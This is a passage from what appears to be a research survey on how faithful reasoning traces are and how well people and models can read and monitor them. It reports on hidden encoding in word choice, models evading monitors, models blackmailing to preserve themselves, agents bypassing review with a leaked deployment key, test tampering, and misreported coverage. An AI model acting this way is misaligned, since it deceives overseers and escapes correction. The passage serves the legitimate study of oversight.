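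They trained a small Qwen model with outcome rewards on each of 40 reasoning tasks. The score fell on 19 of them, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. To check what the low scores meant, they also trained the model to answer the same tasks without reasoning. This worked about as well, and slightly better on average, on tasks where the trace had ended up both unimportant and uninformative to another model. On the other tasks, reasoning raised accuracy by about 18 points. This confirmation is useful because it doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a trace that is cut off partway.

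Low scores were fairly easy to raise. On eight tasks where the score had been close to zero, fine-tuning on just 64 worked solutions from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised it to about 0.4, compared with about 0.05 without the fine-tuning. Adding the score to the reward also raised it, with no loss of accuracy. Rewarding the score carries some risk, though, because a model can also get a high score by putting off anything decisive until the last few tokens.

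More basically, truncation and similar edits can end up measuring mostly whether a model copies an answer that is in front of it. Many worked solutions end with a line that states the answer. When researchers deleted only that line from solutions to school mathematics problems, a small Qwen model became about 19 times less sensitive to damage near the end of the solution. When they instead kept correct reasoning and attached a wrong final answer, models with about 7 billion parameters from five families got almost every problem wrong.

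The content of a trace still seems to matter in the newer models. *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy rises as a model receives more of a trace, mainly because of its relevant content rather than its length or general style of reasoning. In another experiment, the first fifth of a trace was sometimes enough for a weaker model to solve problems it had previously failed. The weaker model could hardly have done this if the useful content were in a private code.

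### What becomes of an inserted mistake

The effect of inserting a mistake depends on whether the model can keep reasoning afterward. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a design that corrupts single steps at different positions and deletes everything after them, so the model cannot notice the error in a later step. Lanham and colleagues let the model keep writing. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, strong models received wrong partial traces from weaker ones. They often backtracked and recovered when allowed to continue, but often stuck with the weaker model's wrong answer when they had to answer immediately. The same wrong step can therefore appear to determine the answer in one test and appear harmless in the other.

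An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Suppose an experimenter changes 24% to 20% in a sentence of the trace and the model still answers 7.2%. The model may have ignored the sentence, in which case a reader shouldn't rely on that sentence, or it may have checked the sentence against the question and rejected it, which would mean it was using the trace carefully. The experimenter can tell which if the model writes "wait, the question says 24%", but often it writes nothing like that. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark that inserts flawed reasoning into traces, found signs of such silent corrections most often in mathematics, where the answer changed without a coherent justification. In mathematics and code generation, the most common failure was that the answer didn't follow the altered reasoning. In legal and logical tasks, the models more often failed to keep to a consistent position after the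 insertion.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changes one step of a trace, cuts the trace there and makes the model continue. It finds that task difficulty also affects whether the written reasoning constrains the answer, and that being able to predict an answer from a trace doesn't guarantee that changing the trace will change the answer. The experiment is artificial, but agents increasingly read steps they didn't write, such as a tool's output or another agent's trace, so whether a planted error affects the answer is a practical question.

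### Rewording a trace to look for a hidden message

A model could encode reasoning in its choice between synonyms, or between bullet points and numbered lists, and then use that choice in a later step. A human reader would see the choice as only a matter of style.

Rewording a trace tests whether its text carries information beyond its ordinary meaning, because it keeps that meaning and disrupts anything else the wording encodes. If the model's accuracy holds, the ordinary meaning was probably enough. If accuracy drops, either the wording carried something else or the rewording damaged the model's work in some other way.

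That second possibility is a serious problem with reasoning models, because text unlike their own can disrupt them. In one trial, asking a model to divide its reasoning into marked blocks, with no rewording, lowered its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, by about 7 points. A 2025 experiment on an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided this problem by rewording the traces before training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 of the model's correct mathematical traces. One copy of the base model then learned to reason from the originals and another from the paraphrases. If the originals had relied on a code in their phrasing, the second copy should have done worse.

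The two copies scored very nearly the same on MATH. Training on empty traces or training a copy to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering worked poorly, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Deleting words at random lowered accuracy equally for originals and paraphrases, but this is weak evidence because a base model has trouble learning from badly damaged text anyway.

A paraphrase won't destroy every possible code, but it is possible to put a rough limit on what remains. If rewording removes at least a share s of the encoded information, and accuracy falls by g as a result, then the total contribution E of encoding satisfies

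E ≤ g / s

on the assumption that the loss is proportional to the information removed. In discussion of the experiment, one participant thought it safe to put s at 20% or more. The limit then came to about 7 points of accuracy, while having a trace at all was worth over 50. By the same formula, a gap of 5 points in some future model would leave room for a contribution of up to 25 points, which the participant said would be very concerning.

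The paraphrases also show why this result can't establish that people read the traces correctly. In one trace, the model correctly calculates csc 330° = −2 and writes that it will double-check. In the paraphrase, this becomes "This is wrong", followed by the double-check, which reverses the model's opinion of a correct result. Training on text like this still worked about as well, so accuracy on mathematics problems evidently doesn't depend on every sentence keeping its meaning. A paraphraser could misread an agent's remarks about oversight in the same way without lowering accuracy on those problems.

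Rewording a trace can expose semantic drift, in which a word takes on a private meaning, but only on tasks where that meaning affects the outcome. For example, a paraphraser might replace "watchers" in one of o3's traces with "guards". If "watchers" meant the people grading the run, the behaviour that depended on that meaning might change.

For current models, the main evidence comes from OpenAI, which reports that it has seen no sign of encoded reasoning in Astra. It infers that Astra's ability to evade monitors may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is sensible, because a model that can't hide a long argument inside innocent-looking text can keep the argument out of its trace only if it can work it out without writing. However, Astra's no-CoT results showed that the amount of reasoning models can do without writing is growing.

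### Resampling from a chosen step

The edits described so far insert text from elsewhere into a trace or remove text from it. In resampling, the model writes the alternative text itself. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used resampling to work out which sentences of a trace matter, applying the following procedure to each sentence.

1. Keep the trace up to and including the sentence, let the model continue 100 times, and record the answers.
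2. Go back to just before the sentence and let the model write a different one and continue, again 100 times.
3. Discard the continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compare the two sets of answers.

Suppose 82 of 100 continuations reach the right answer with a step in place, and 47 of 100 without it. The step's effect is 0.82 − 0.47 = 0.35. For another step, the counts are 82 and 80, so the effect is 0.02.

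With 100 continuations on each side, the first estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.12, so the step clearly matters. The second has a margin of about 0.11, so the true effect could be zero or modest in either direction. Distinguishing a true effect of 0.02 from zero would take about 3,000 continuations on each side.

The third item on the list is easy to underrate. If the experimenter keeps the 100 genuine replacements but also 40 that restate the original step and succeed 82% of the time, the success rate without the step appears to be 57%, and the measured effect shrinks from 0.35 to 0.25.

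Because a wrong answer can change into another wrong answer, Bogdan and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers:

importance(S) = D_KL( p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) )

A is the answers when sentence S is kept, and A′ is the answers when S is replaced with T. T ≉ S means that the two sentences differ in meaning, and D_KL is the KL divergence. If answers are counted only as right or wrong, the two invented steps score about 0.31 and 0.001.

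A separate model judges whether T and S differ by turning each sentence into a vector and measuring how close the vectors are. That model can misread the trace too. If training has led the reasoning model to use a word in a private sense, the filter may discard replacements that differ in meaning and keep some that don't.

Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The most important sentences set out a plan or expressed doubt, for example by going back on an earlier step. Sentences containing recalled facts or calculations mattered less.

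Interrupting the same traces and demanding an answer gave a different ranking, with calculations at the top. A problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has shows why. The model starts from five digits of four bits each, which gives 20, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits, so the answer is 19. Expected accuracy falls steadily over several sentences as the model pursues 20, then rises sharply in sentence 13, when the model turns to converting the number to decimal. Demanding an answer right after sentence 13 would show no benefit, because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. The later calculations produce the 19, but they are nearly certain to follow once the model has decided to convert the number.

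This method takes a lot of compute. These traces averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Generating 100 continuations from every sentence, with half the trace still to be written on average, takes about 30 million tokens per trace. The method also works only when outcomes vary. If an agent does the same thing in every continuation, each step gets a score of zero, however much the agent relies on it. Bogdan and colleagues avoided this by choosing suitable problems, but a developer investigating a particular run can't switch to a different one.

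### Steps that come back and steps with a substitute

A model may put a deleted step back. This could have happened with the invented step that scored 0.02. Suppose that in 90 of the 100 continuations without the step, the model wrote the same idea a few sentences later, and 75 of those succeeded. In the other 10, the model never wrote the idea, and 5 succeeded. The total is the same 80 successes as in the example, but the success rate without the idea is 50%, so the idea's effect is more like 0.32.

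Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by removing the idea each time it reappears. They call the number of removals needed the idea's resilience, and they measure the idea's importance only in continuations where it stays away. This is an improvement, but it introduces a selection problem. The continuations that never return to the idea may have taken a different approach from the start, which could explain some of the difference in results.

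Several steps can also support the same decision. Suppose an agent writes that the tests are slow and that the customer only needs a demonstration, and then skips the tests. If either reason is enough on its own, deleting just one changes nothing, so each scores zero. Deleting both might stop the agent from skipping the tests. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't fully handle such cases. Testing every pair in a trace of 144 sentences would take 10,296 comparisons, so in practice someone has to guess which steps belong together by reading the text.

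### Edits the model would never write

Macar and colleagues also compared foreign text with text the model might have written itself. They used a test in which models blackmail a man over an affair, apparently to preserve themselves. At influential points in the trace, they inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar thoughts. These sentences were handwritten or taken from another model or from a different trace by the same model, and they had little effect on how often the model went on to blackmail. When the researchers instead resampled until the model produced such a sentence itself, the effects were much larger, and for some kinds of sentence blackmail stopped completely.

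About a quarter of the foreign sentences had no visible effect even on the passage right after them, compared with 11% of the resampled ones, which helps explain the difference. The model often ignored text that didn't fit or soon overrode it. So a developer who inserted a stock warning and saw no change would be wrong to conclude that written reasoning doesn't influence the model.

Some of the advantage may come from the content of the resampled sentences. A researcher might write that blackmail is wrong, whereas the model might generate a sentence that also includes a plan to write to the board, and plans have large effects. The researchers matched the sentences by topic, which doesn't ensure that they commit the model to the same course of action.

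### Stated motives and unstated hints

Macar and colleagues found that removing sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" from the blackmail traces made almost no difference to the decision, though a reader would naturally take them as the motive. They were also the easiest kind of sentence to remove in all four models tested. Their importance was between 0.001 and 0.003, about the same as for the invented step with 82 and 80 successes. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail mattered more. The researchers suggest that the talk of survival mostly rationalises a decision that comes from noticing the leverage and forming a plan.

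If they are right, a reader who took the stated motive at face value misread the trace, even though it looked like a confession. But the evidence is about the effect of sentences, and a motive can affect what the model does without being stated. After the sentence about survival is removed, the prompt still describes the threat to the model, and the planning sentences may already reflect it. To test the motive itself, the experimenter would have to remove the threat from the prompt and see whether the blackmail stops.

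Resampling can also reveal an influence that a trace doesn't mention. Macar and colleagues collected 40 traces in which a model followed a hint to a wrong answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted growing portions of each trace under the same question with the hint removed, and had the model finish 100 times from each point. The more of the trace the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had influenced the text throughout, affecting what the model recalled and what it questioned. Across their traces, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Consistent with this, Zaman and Srivastava used a different calculation and found that traces written under a hint significantly shifted the answer even when they never mentioned the hint.

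So an omitted influence may affect the text in ways no reader would notice. Each sentence can be true and relevant even when the choice of what to include is biased. In the supplier example, the director's email might lead the agent to look harder for problems with the second supplier, and every problem it found could be real.

### Load-bearing for another reason

A model's answer can depend on a step that readers misunderstand. The small Llama model that wrote about "the cost of the dog" subtracted a discount from that cost and got the right price for grooming. Removing that line might well have made the answer wrong. This would confirm that the line mattered, but it wouldn't show whether the line was about buying a dog.

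The words in a trace can also improve a model's answer regardless of the argument they belong to. Experiments that give models fixed explanations suggest that much of the benefit comes from the words themselves and from which words appear near each other. A sentence such as "the patient has a fever, which rules out an allergy" might improve a diagnosis because the word "fever" makes the model more likely to mention infections, even if the model doesn't use the stated inference. Deleting the sentence would lower accuracy whether the model used the inference or only the word.

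A better edit changes the claim and leaves nearly everything else in place. If the sentence instead reads "the patient has a fever, which is consistent with an allergy", most of the words are the same but the inference is gone. A model that was using the inference should now consider allergies more often, while one that was responding to the word "fever" should behave much as before. The experimenter has to commit to an interpretation of the step to design such an edit, and the result can then be evidence against that interpretation.

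## How accurately people and models judge what a trace shows

Researchers can remove or resample a step to test whether it affected what the model wrote next. They then ask a person or a model which steps mattered and count how often the answer matches the test result. Other researchers use problems so regular that a program can check every line of a trace.

### People choosing the step that mattered

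In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested 80 people recruited online, all native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each person answered 50 questions about traces that DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 easy GSM8K problems, all of which the models solved.

Each question showed the problem and the trace up to a marked target sentence. Four earlier sentences were labeled with letters, and participants had to choose the one whose removal would make the model write a different target sentence. As a hint, they saw how the replacement sentence began.

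To find the right answers, the researchers deleted one earlier sentence at a time, kept the others, and had the model write the target sentence again. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random sampling couldn't cause a difference. Another model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers counted a rating of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out everything in between. They checked 200 sentences by hand and found no mistakes in the ratings.

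Participants averaged 29% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%, and the best of them scored 48%. Neither a scientific or technical background nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. On half the questions, at least half the participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's. The Qwen score is below chance, which suggests that participants shared a mistaken idea of how the text worked. But only about 25 questions used Qwen's traces, so a handful of misleading ones could have produced this result.

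In one question, R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64 with a discount, then writes "Wait, is that right?" At least half the participants chose the line that calculates the discounted price, but the right answer was the opening of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, R1 stated the total instead of checking it.

R1 may have been almost equally likely to check or to finish. Suppose the probabilities were 51% for checking and 49% for finishing. Deleting a filler phrase could change them to 49% and 51%, and because the model always takes the more likely option, the check would count as dependent on the phrase. The participants would then have missed only a tiny influence, and they could still have fully understood how R1 calculated the price of the glasses.

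In another question, the target sentence multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get the number in Charleston. Most participants chose an earlier sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The model needs that fact, but the trace repeats it just before the target, so deleting the earlier sentence changed nothing.

The low scores therefore suggest that people can't tell by reading which sentence a model will react to, but they don't show that people misunderstood the arithmetic. Someone would need to know which sentence the model reacts to in order to explain why an agent stopped to check its work in one run and not in another.

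### Text as stored state

Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) later argued in *State over Tokens* that a trace is the stored state of a computation, which the model reads back to continue, and that people should stop treating it as a narrative of the model's thinking.

They compare the model to someone who solves a problem on a whiteboard one word at a time, and whose memory resets after each word. This person might do several steps in their head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that no one else would understand.

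Levy and colleagues illustrate two possible misunderstandings with the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on), each of which is a sum of products of the earlier ones. A program that stores this list needs every number on it to find the next, but the list doesn't record the sums and products. In the same way, a trace can be essential to an answer yet leave out most of the work. The program could also add 10 to each number before storing it and subtract 10 when reading it back. The list would then contain 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but anyone who took those numbers at face value would misread them.

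The example shows that text can be useful to a model without meaning what it appears to mean, but it doesn't show that models use such codes. This code is also easy to detect, because applying the rule for Catalan numbers to 11, 11, 12 and 15 as written gives 594 instead of 24. Ordinary sentences can't be checked this way. Levy and colleagues suggest that even "I need to reconsider this approach" might serve some purpose other than reconsidering.

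Text can also store a computation and still be readable, like a shopkeeper's running total. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on human text may encourage models to store intermediate results in words that keep their ordinary meaning. The experiment in which a model learned equally well from Claude's original and reworded traces supports this for mathematics. Levy and colleagues still expect some tension, because the text that best helps a model continue may not best explain what the model is doing.

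### Models judging which step mattered

It also matters whether monitors can recognise the steps that changed an outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's importance with a quantity from reinforcement learning, its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches a given answer when it continues from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability after step a is added to s. In most of the study, that answer is the one the original trace ended with, whether right or wrong.

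In a trace for a geometry problem, for example, the model twice suspects a mistake, in two sentences that look much alike. The first time, it decides to recheck the problem set-up, and the probability of its eventual answer stays the same. The second time, it suspects the coordinates of one point, which leads it to a wrong sign. The probability rises from about 0.52 to about 0.94, so this step has an advantage of 0.42.

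Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at each step, mostly for mathematics problems and small Qwen models. To separate real changes from noise, they looked for places where the probability moved to a new level and stayed there. They called a step consequential if they were confident that the change was larger than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps were consequential in the traces for their main test, which Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its long reasoning mode off.

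The readers were Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and no people took part. When Du and colleagues simply asked these models to rate each step's advantage, larger models did better, but the best scored only about a ninth of the achievable maximum on one group of problems and a sixth on another.

They then fine-tuned the same models on traces with measured values. The table shows what share of the steps that these trained critics ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were actually consequential. The estimated ceiling is below 100% because the measurements are noisy.

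| | Trained critics | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, familiar problem sets | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Wrong answers, new problem set | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Right answers, familiar problem sets | 8–16% | 72% |
| Right answers, new problem set | 18–29% | 56% |

If a critic picked 50 of 10,000 steps from correct solutions to familiar kinds of problems, only 4 to 8 of those steps would be consequential. If it picked them from wrong solutions, 28 to 30 would be.

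Du and colleagues suggest two reasons for this difference. In many wrong solutions, the consequential step was the one that stated the final answer, as though the model had made up an answer at the end, so a critic could do well by flagging the last line. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the idea that made a solution work.

The definition of advantage probably contributes too. Suppose two models write the same correct sentence, "Convert the number to decimal." The first model would nearly always have written this step anyway, so its chance of success rises only from 0.90 to 0.92. The second rarely writes it, so its chance rises from 0.40 to 0.90. The sentence has an advantage of 0.02 in the first trace and 0.50 in the second, and a reader can't tell which is which without knowing what each model would otherwise have written. Fine-tuning should supply some of that knowledge,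 but the critics still did poorly on correct solutions, and the largest critic did about as well as the smallest on familiar problems.

Advantage, like other resampling scores, is zero for a logically necessary step if the model would reach the same answer whichever way it continued. A judge who calls such a step important would misjudge its advantage, even though the reasoning does depend on the step.

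The measure is more revealing when it finds no consequential step in a whole trace. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 accounts of personal conflicts and asked who was in the wrong. When the prompt didn't suggest an answer, 58% of the traces contained a consequential step, compared with only 15% when it did. A reader of the other 85% would still see reasoning about the case, though the model's answer was mostly settled before the trace began.

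### Right answers with faulty working

Readers may also assume that a correct answer comes with correct working. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does, using artificial school maths problems from iGSM. The problem generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check a trace line by line. The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter model from scratch, using only valid traces without unnecessary steps. The training problems took up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems took 23.

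| Operations needed | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 4,096 | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Invalid traces that passed checks of syntax and arithmetic | 19 | 200 | 384 |

On the hardest problems, over half of the invalid traces were well formed and contained no arithmetic errors. Their only fault was that they didn't match the problem, usually because a step used the wrong quantity. These traces are the most likely to mislead a reader, and they accompanied about 16% of the correct answers. Most of the other invalid traces were too malformed for the program to parse.

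In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (parts of the intestine). To count a manatee's organs, a trace should add the glands to the ilea, which gives 39. If it added the manatees to the ilea instead, it would also get 39 but fail the check.

Coincidences like this are common in iGSM because its arithmetic is all modulo 23, which leaves only 23 possible values. On the hardest problems, 377 of the correct answers had traces whose main fault was a wrong input. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the result happened to have the right value, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero removed the error. The 31.6% figure therefore probably wouldn't hold for ordinary arithmetic.

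An invalid trace can also accurately record what the model computed: a model that wrote down the sum of manatees and ilea may have computed that sum. Puduppully and colleagues warn that they didn't measure whether the traces reflect the computation behind the answers, or how well a safety monitor would perform. Useful reasoning may still have taken place inside the network, and they don't think results from small models on synthetic problems can be extended directly to frontier systems. But they think it is unjustified to assume that traces that are reliable on familiar tasks will stay reliable on harder ones. In their experiment, validity declined even though training gave the model no reason to hide anything.

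Puduppully and colleagues also tested whether a tidy trace is evidence of planning. Earlier researchers had inferred planning from the fact that models trained on iGSM compute only the quantities a question requires. But every training question asked about the last quantity in a chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about a different quantity in the same problem, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and from 1.3% to 9.6% in a version with more irrelevant facts. Most of the extra steps led towards the quantity in the original question, so some of the apparent planning was habit. Still, over 90% of the correct answers to the new questions had no unnecessary steps, so the model usually did adjust.

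### Training on corrupted traces

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, who worked on the iGSM study, also co-wrote *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained small transformers to find paths through mazes, using traces that listed the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm. For some models, they deliberately broke the link between trace and problem by swapping the traces between mazes, so that each maze came with its correct path but the record of a search through a different maze.

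A model trained without traces solved 10.0% of mazes of one type. Training on correct traces raised this to 79.9%, and training on swapped traces raised it to 83.3%. On a second type, the model trained on swapped traces solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the model trained on correct traces. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace.

Kambhampati's group drew on this work in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens* (2025). The paper suggests that accuracy may depend on a consistent pattern in the training data rather than on what the tokens mean.

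The later results on iGSM limit that conclusion. On problems within the training range, a model trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly, while a model trained without traces answered 88%. On problems with 15 operations, the scores were 20% with swapped traces, 25% with none and 99% with correct ones. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that harder iGSM problems require more steps in sequence, while the unfamiliar mazes differed only in layout and kept the same grid size. If so, a model can write irrelevant text and still answer correctly when its network can solve the problem without the text, but it needs relevant text for longer calculations.

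However, training traces can help a model even when they aren't readable. In another version, the researchers scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each trace, which kept all the names and numbers but made those sentences impossible to follow. The model trained on these traces solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, three times as many as the model trained without traces.

Results with pretrained language models were mixed. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) trained models to answer questions about a passage, using traces that cited either the right facts or the wrong ones. On questions about events that overlap in time, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.9% after training on the incorrect traces and 52.9% after training on the correct ones. On questions that people had typed into Bing, training on correct traces gave the higher score, 26.3% against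 20.3%.

These experiments show that a model can learn to write a fluent but irrelevant trace and then answer correctly. They are weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers supplied the mismatched text themselves. Anyone who compared a swapped trace with its maze would also notice the mismatch.

Valmeekam and colleagues took the models trained on correct traces and trained them further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. For the second type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For the first type, accuracy also rose, but the share with a valid trace increased slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Outcome rewards can therefore make traces less valid as answers improve, but they don't always.

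### Traces that people find clear

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, collected ratings that cast doubt on whether readers can tell when they have understood a trace. They divided 100 people into four groups, showed each group one kind of trace for the same five questions, and collected the ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

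| | R1's own traces | Summaries of them | Explanations written afterwards | Traces built by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped me understand why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Consistent with the facts provided | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mentally demanding | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |

Bhambri and colleagues emphasise that three of four models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces, although people found these traces the hardest to follow.

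The first row is more relevant to misreading. GPT-4o-mini wrote the summaries and explanations. A program assembled the last kind of trace from the question type and the relevant fact, so it didn't record any model's reasoning. Yet people rated it highest for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion. The study didn't test whether anyone's understanding was correct, but it suggests that text unrelated to how a model worked can make people feel well informed about it.

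### Whether expert readers would do better

The 29% figure is not a good estimate of how well experts understand a frontier agent. An experienced analyst at an AI company differs in many ways from someone who takes an online test for an hour. The models that Du, Puduppully, Valmeekam and their colleagues studied were also tiny by current standards, and the tasks were mostly mathematics problems, mazes and simple questions.

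Expertise may help less than expected. In Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg's study, participants read traces from R1, which has 671 billion parameters, on problems easy enough that a lack of subject knowledge was hardly an obstacle. The 68 participants who already knew about reasoning text scored 29%, and the 12 who didn't scored 30%. Analysts could practise on steps whose influence had been measured, but Du and colleagues' critics had that kind of practice and still did poorly on correct solutions. Frontier agents also produce much longer traces than these, and their tasks are harder to check.

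Before designing a tool for finding errors in traces, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026, *When the Chain Breaks*) surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well. Four said they had difficulty connecting premises to conclusions when a trace corrected itself or branched. The survey didn't measure how often they got the connections wrong.

A more serious limitation is that an overseer seldom needs to know which sentence prompted the next one. Suppose an agent writes, "The review queue is slow. The deployment key is in the settings file. I'll use it to publish the change directly." A reader may not be able to tell which of the first two sentences prompted the third, but will still know that the agent plans to skip the review. In OpenAI's first coding experiment, GPT-4o could catch most of the cheating by recognising a plan, without ranking the sentences that led to it.

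What influenced the model matters again when a developer wants to prevent the behaviour. Faster reviews might stop it if the slow queue prompted the plan, but would change little if finding the key prompted it. In that case, the developer should move the key. A developer who misjudges the cause may apply the wrong remedy and believe the problem is solved.

Puduppully and colleagues cite an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, published in August 2026, of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. The investigators read the raw traces and reported that agents had recruited others into risky experiments, and that one had considered sacrificing its own success for the good of the group. They could check the recruitment against the agents' messages to one another and their actions. Establishing whether the thought of sacrifice influenced that agent's next action is much harder, because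 it requires judging the effect of a particular passage, which both people and models have found difficult even in school mathematics.

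## Testing an interpretation by what it predicts

If people understand a trace, they should predict the agent's behaviour better with it than without it. An experimenter can check those predictions without knowing what happened inside the network. Readers may know what the agent is about to do even if they can't tell which sentence of the trace led to the next.

### Committing to a reading

The coding agent wrote, "The coverage summary makes illusions. Shorten it and submit." One reader thinks "illusions" means deception, and another thinks it means an earlier mistake. Either reader could probably explain whatever the agent did next after seeing it, so both have to predict it beforehand.

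1. Each reader writes down what the word means and can't revise this later.
2. The experimenter runs the agent on new tasks and collects the traces that contain the word, without the reports that followed.
3. The readers predict whether each report overstates how thoroughly the agent tested the program.
4. The experimenter compares their predictions with the actual reports, and with predictions from people who saw either no trace or a trace from a different run.

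The trace from a different run is a control, because readers can learn from any trace what the tasks are like and how the agent usually behaves. Suppose people predict correctly 60% of the time with no trace, 68% with a trace from another run and 80% with the trace from the run in question. Then only 12 of the 20 points gained come from information specific to that run.

Researchers first used this idea to test explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed measuring counterfactual simulatability, which is whether people can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, people will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled them. The tested explanations often led to wrong predictions,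 and the more plausible ones were no more reliable.

A model writes a trace to get a task done, rather than to explain its behaviour. The trace may contain nothing about how the model would behave in a very different situation, so someone can read it correctly and still fail to predict that behaviour. A failed prediction is better evidence of misreading when the trace should cover the new situation.

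### What the model gets from its own text

The model that wrote a trace also reads it, and its use of the text gives a standard for other readers. Let π be the model's probability for an output O after a prompt X and a trace Z, which an experimenter can estimate by letting the model continue many times. Let q be the probability that another reader gives. The reader's average shortfall is

E[ log π(O | X, Z) − log q(O | X, Z) ]

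This is an average KL divergence, so it is never negative, and it is zero only if the reader's forecasts match the model's behaviour. In the earlier example, the agent repairs the code half the time and tampers with the tests the other half, and its trace carries one bit of information about which it will do. A reader who picks the right outcome 80% of the time, and is 80% confident each time, falls short by about 0.72 bits and so has extracted only a little more than a quarter of the information in the trace.

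If the model gets much more from its trace than other readers do, the text holds information that they miss. The text may have a private meaning, or the readers may be less capable or less familiar with the model's habits. For example, a trace might stop at "now the usual clean-up", which is enough for the model because it always does the same thing next. Readers could learn such habits from some of the model's earlier runs. Rewording the trace in plain English would help to rule out a private meaning.

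### Whether weaker models can use a trace

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, used much weaker models as readers. They gave Phi-3-Mini and a small Llama model longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's trace, and checked each time whether the weaker model could finish the problem correctly. They call the average accuracy across all portions transfer utility:

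TU(T) = (1/|X|) · Σ_x μ_T(x)

Here X is the set of percentages of the trace shown, from 2% to 100%, and μ_T(x) is the weaker models' accuracy after reading the first x% of model T's traces. If a weaker model can solve a problem after reading 30% of one trace but needs 80% of another, the first trace scores about 0.7 and the second about 0.2.

The three researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. They calculated transfer utility only on problems that all 12 had solved. In a further test, weak monitors judged whether traces on the mathematics problems reached correct answers. Some of the wrong traces were the models' own mistakes. In others, a larger model had inserted a wrong answer partway through and carried it to the conclusion with as few edits as possible. The last two columns of the table give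 the monitors' F1 score, which combines the share of their flags that were right with the share of wrong traces they flagged.

| | Accuracy | Transfer utility, rank out of 12 | F1, planted errors | F1, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate model, but its traces gave weaker models little help. Across all 12 models, the correlation between accuracy and transfer utility was only −0.39. Kimi, the third most accurate, had the highest transfer utility, so high accuracy doesn't rule out traces that weaker models can use. Longer traces tended to score higher, but the ranking stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length.

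In mathematics, monitors raised fewer false alarms on models with high transfer utility. On the science questions, there was no such link after controlling for length. Roytburg and colleagues attribute this to the monitors' lack of scientific knowledge.

If such weak readers succeed, that is evidence against a private code. But the weaker model only has to reach the right answer, and a useful equation may be enough for that. It doesn't have to work out why the stronger model chose an approach or what it intended. Low transfer utility is also ambiguous, because a skipped step can stop a weaker model as easily as a word with an unfamiliar meaning can.

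### OpenAI's tests of monitors

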